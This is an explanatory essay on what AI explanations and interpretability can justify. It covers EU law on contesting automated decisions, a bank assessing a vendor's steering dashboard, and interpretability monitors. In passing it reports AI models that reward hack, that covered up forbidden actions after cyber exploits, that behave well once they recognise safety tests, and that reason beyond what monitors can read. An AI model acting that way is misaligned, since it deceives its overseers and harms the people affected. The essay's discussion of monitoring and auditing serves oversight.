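European law gives people some help in contesting a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

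Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including those that judge a person's creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Orgad and colleagues cite Article 86 when they say the Act mandates explainability for high-risk AI systems, but the article is narrower than that.

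Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to use the article should check the current consolidated text.

Neither article gives an applicant the right to alter the model. A successful challenge under Article 22 can lead a person at the bank to reverse the refusal, but the same model may refuse the next applicant for the same reason. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the decision, but its wording does not require the lender to work out the easiest way for them to get a different one.

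A lender that must explain its decisions may have to avoid models whose decisions it can't explain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that opacity is a legal barrier to using AI in some areas, such as mortgage assessments.

### Explanation without control

Explaining a model's mistakes to people who can't correct them can make matters worse. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested this in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), using a model that sorted emails into "hockey" and "baseball". They trained it on only 16 emails, and it was right about 76.5% of the time. They asked 180 participants, recruited online, to imagine sorting their boss's inbox and deciding whether to use the model.

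Each participant reviewed 20 emails, five of which the model had sorted wrongly. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Some could correct the predictions, some could suggest better words, and some could give no feedback. The table shows how many expected to feel frustrated if they used the model.

| Feedback allowed | Without explanations | With explanations |
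|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| Correcting predictions | 27% | 62% |
| Suggesting words | 23% | 48% |

In a second experiment, also with 180 participants, the model was about 95% accurate. People were less frustrated, but asking them to suggest words without showing them an explanation lowered their trust. In both experiments, participants generally expected the model to improve even if they had given no feedback.

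The researchers told participants that the model would be updated after the 20 emails, but they never used the feedback. The lower frustration therefore came from believing that feedback would matter. A company could get the same result with a feedback button that does nothing, so users' satisfaction is not evidence that they have any control. A customer who relies on being able to correct a product should ask what the vendor does with corrections and check whether the same mistake comes back.

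The task was simple and the stakes were imaginary. Smith-Renner and colleagues also measured people's perceptions, not the quality of their decisions. The frustration might well be worth it if the explanations stopped people from relying on a poor model. Participants who saw explanations did trust the weaker model less, which was reasonable because it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

### A firm with a vendor's dashboard

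Suppose a bank is choosing an assistant to answer customers' questions. A vendor shows the bank a dashboard with a feature labelled "pressure selling". The feature is active on pushy sales talk and inactive during the demonstration, and the dashboard has a slider for reducing it.

To justify buying the product, the bank needs evidence that the assistant works on its own customers' questions and that the slider reduces pressure selling without unacceptable side effects. The label and example texts don't provide that evidence. Prompting outperformed steering in AxBench, so the bank should also find out whether it can get the same result by instructing the assistant not to push products. If it can, the slider isn't worth paying for, even if the label is right.

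Refusing the product requires less evidence, because the bank only has to show that the vendor has given it too little reason to prefer this assistant to others, not that the feature has been mislabelled. However, refusing a product because its dashboard shows something alarming could be a mistake if the rival has the same problem but no dashboard to show it.

Certifying that the assistant never pressures customers would require far more evidence. Suppose the bank runs 300 varied conversations and finds no pressure selling. If the true rate were 1%, the bank would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding none, so it can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. In a million conversations a year, that could mean nearly 10,000 violations. The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test ones.

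An inactive feature doesn't show that the assistant isn't pressuring customers, because the assistant might do so by a route the feature does not track. According to Orgad and colleagues, it is largely unsolved whether interpretability can support credible claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent, even for models whose weights are public. The bank can honestly certify what it tested and how often the assistant failed, but not that pressure selling is impossible.

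### When reading is enough

Reading a model's internal activity can be enough to justify some actions that leave the model unchanged, such as monitoring. A monitor needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour, but the signal does not have to cause it.

A customer might see a report such as *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes to detect this signal in real time. If the probes work on a customer's own tasks, they can justify checking the tasks they flag, but they would not by themselves justify subtracting the signal to make the model honest.

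The justified response to an alarm depends on how often alarms are right. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions involve cheating, and that a monitor flags 90 of those and 1% of the honest ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. If a human review costs $5 and catching a cheat saves $1,000, reviewing a flagged session is justified because it saves about $83 on average, well above the cost of the review. But if ending an honest session costs $200, automatically ending flagged sessions is not justified, because the expected loss is about $183 per flagged session, more than the $83 saved.

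Monitoring and investigation are among the reasons Anthropic recently changed its priorities. Lindsey reports concern that developers will catch fewer problems by reading models' outputs and written reasoning, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Anthropic models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that read the activations directly might reveal some of what is missing from the text.

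Investigators face a similar problem after an incident. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. They can use a reading of the model's internals as a lead, then look for other evidence, such as a faulty training example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find out how researchers had deliberately misaligned a model. They report that agents did better than the baselines when they could use natural language autoencoders, and that some succeeded even without access to the model's training data.

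Readings could also justify withholding a release. If they suggest that a model behaved well in safety tests because it recognised them as tests, the developer has less evidence that it will behave well in use. The developer can justify a delay if the remaining evidence is too weak, even without knowing which component recognised the tests. For the same reason, a customer can keep a new model out of sensitive work until better tests are available. The risk of a false alarm still matters, because a delay withholds a useful product.

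Anthropic runs monitors based on interpretability tools in production, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, according to Lindsey. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute says that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood. Some of the most useful techniques may also get worse as AI develops, so monitors need to be tested again on each new model.

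### What outsiders can test and ask for

Anyone who can send inputs to a model can run experiments on it. The bank could take a question that produced pushy sales talk, change one detail, such as the customer's age, and compare the replies. It should run each version several times, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently. It should also try irrelevant changes of about the same length, to see how much the replies vary when nothing relevant has changed. If the dashboard suggests that mentions of money trouble trigger pressure selling, the bank can write down that prediction before testing new prompts with and without such mentions.

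These tests are good evidence about what happens when the input changes. They are weaker evidence about the labelled feature, because changing a few words in a prompt changes the activity of many features at once. To learn whether the feature matters, the bank needs the vendor to intervene on it. It could ask for:

- **A blind comparison.** The bank supplies prompts that the vendor has not seen. The vendor returns replies from the unchanged assistant, the assistant with the feature reduced, the assistant with a random feature reduced equally strongly, and the assistant with a plain instruction added to the prompt. Someone at the bank scores them without knowing which is which.
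- **Side effects.** The bank chooses the controls. An assistant that no longer pressures anyone may also stop mentioning accounts that a customer has asked about, or give worse advice on unrelated subjects.
- **The failures.** If the vendor tried 50 features and shows the only one that worked, the bank should know about the other 49, and see that one tested again on new prompts.
- **Stability.** Orgad and colleagues recommend checking whether a finding holds for other versions of a model and whether explanations stay the same after small changes to the input. The bank could make the vendor repeat the main tests after every update.
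- **Outside access.** An independent auditor would need to read activations, run interventions of the auditor's own choosing and report unfavourable results.

A vendor may have good reasons to keep its weights secret, but an auditor can still work under a confidentiality agreement or on the vendor's own computers. If the vendor refuses all outside access, the bank can still buy the assistant based on its own input tests, but it should treat the dashboard as a demonstration and pay nothing extra for it. If the model's weights are public, the bank can hire someone to run the interventions without asking the vendor.
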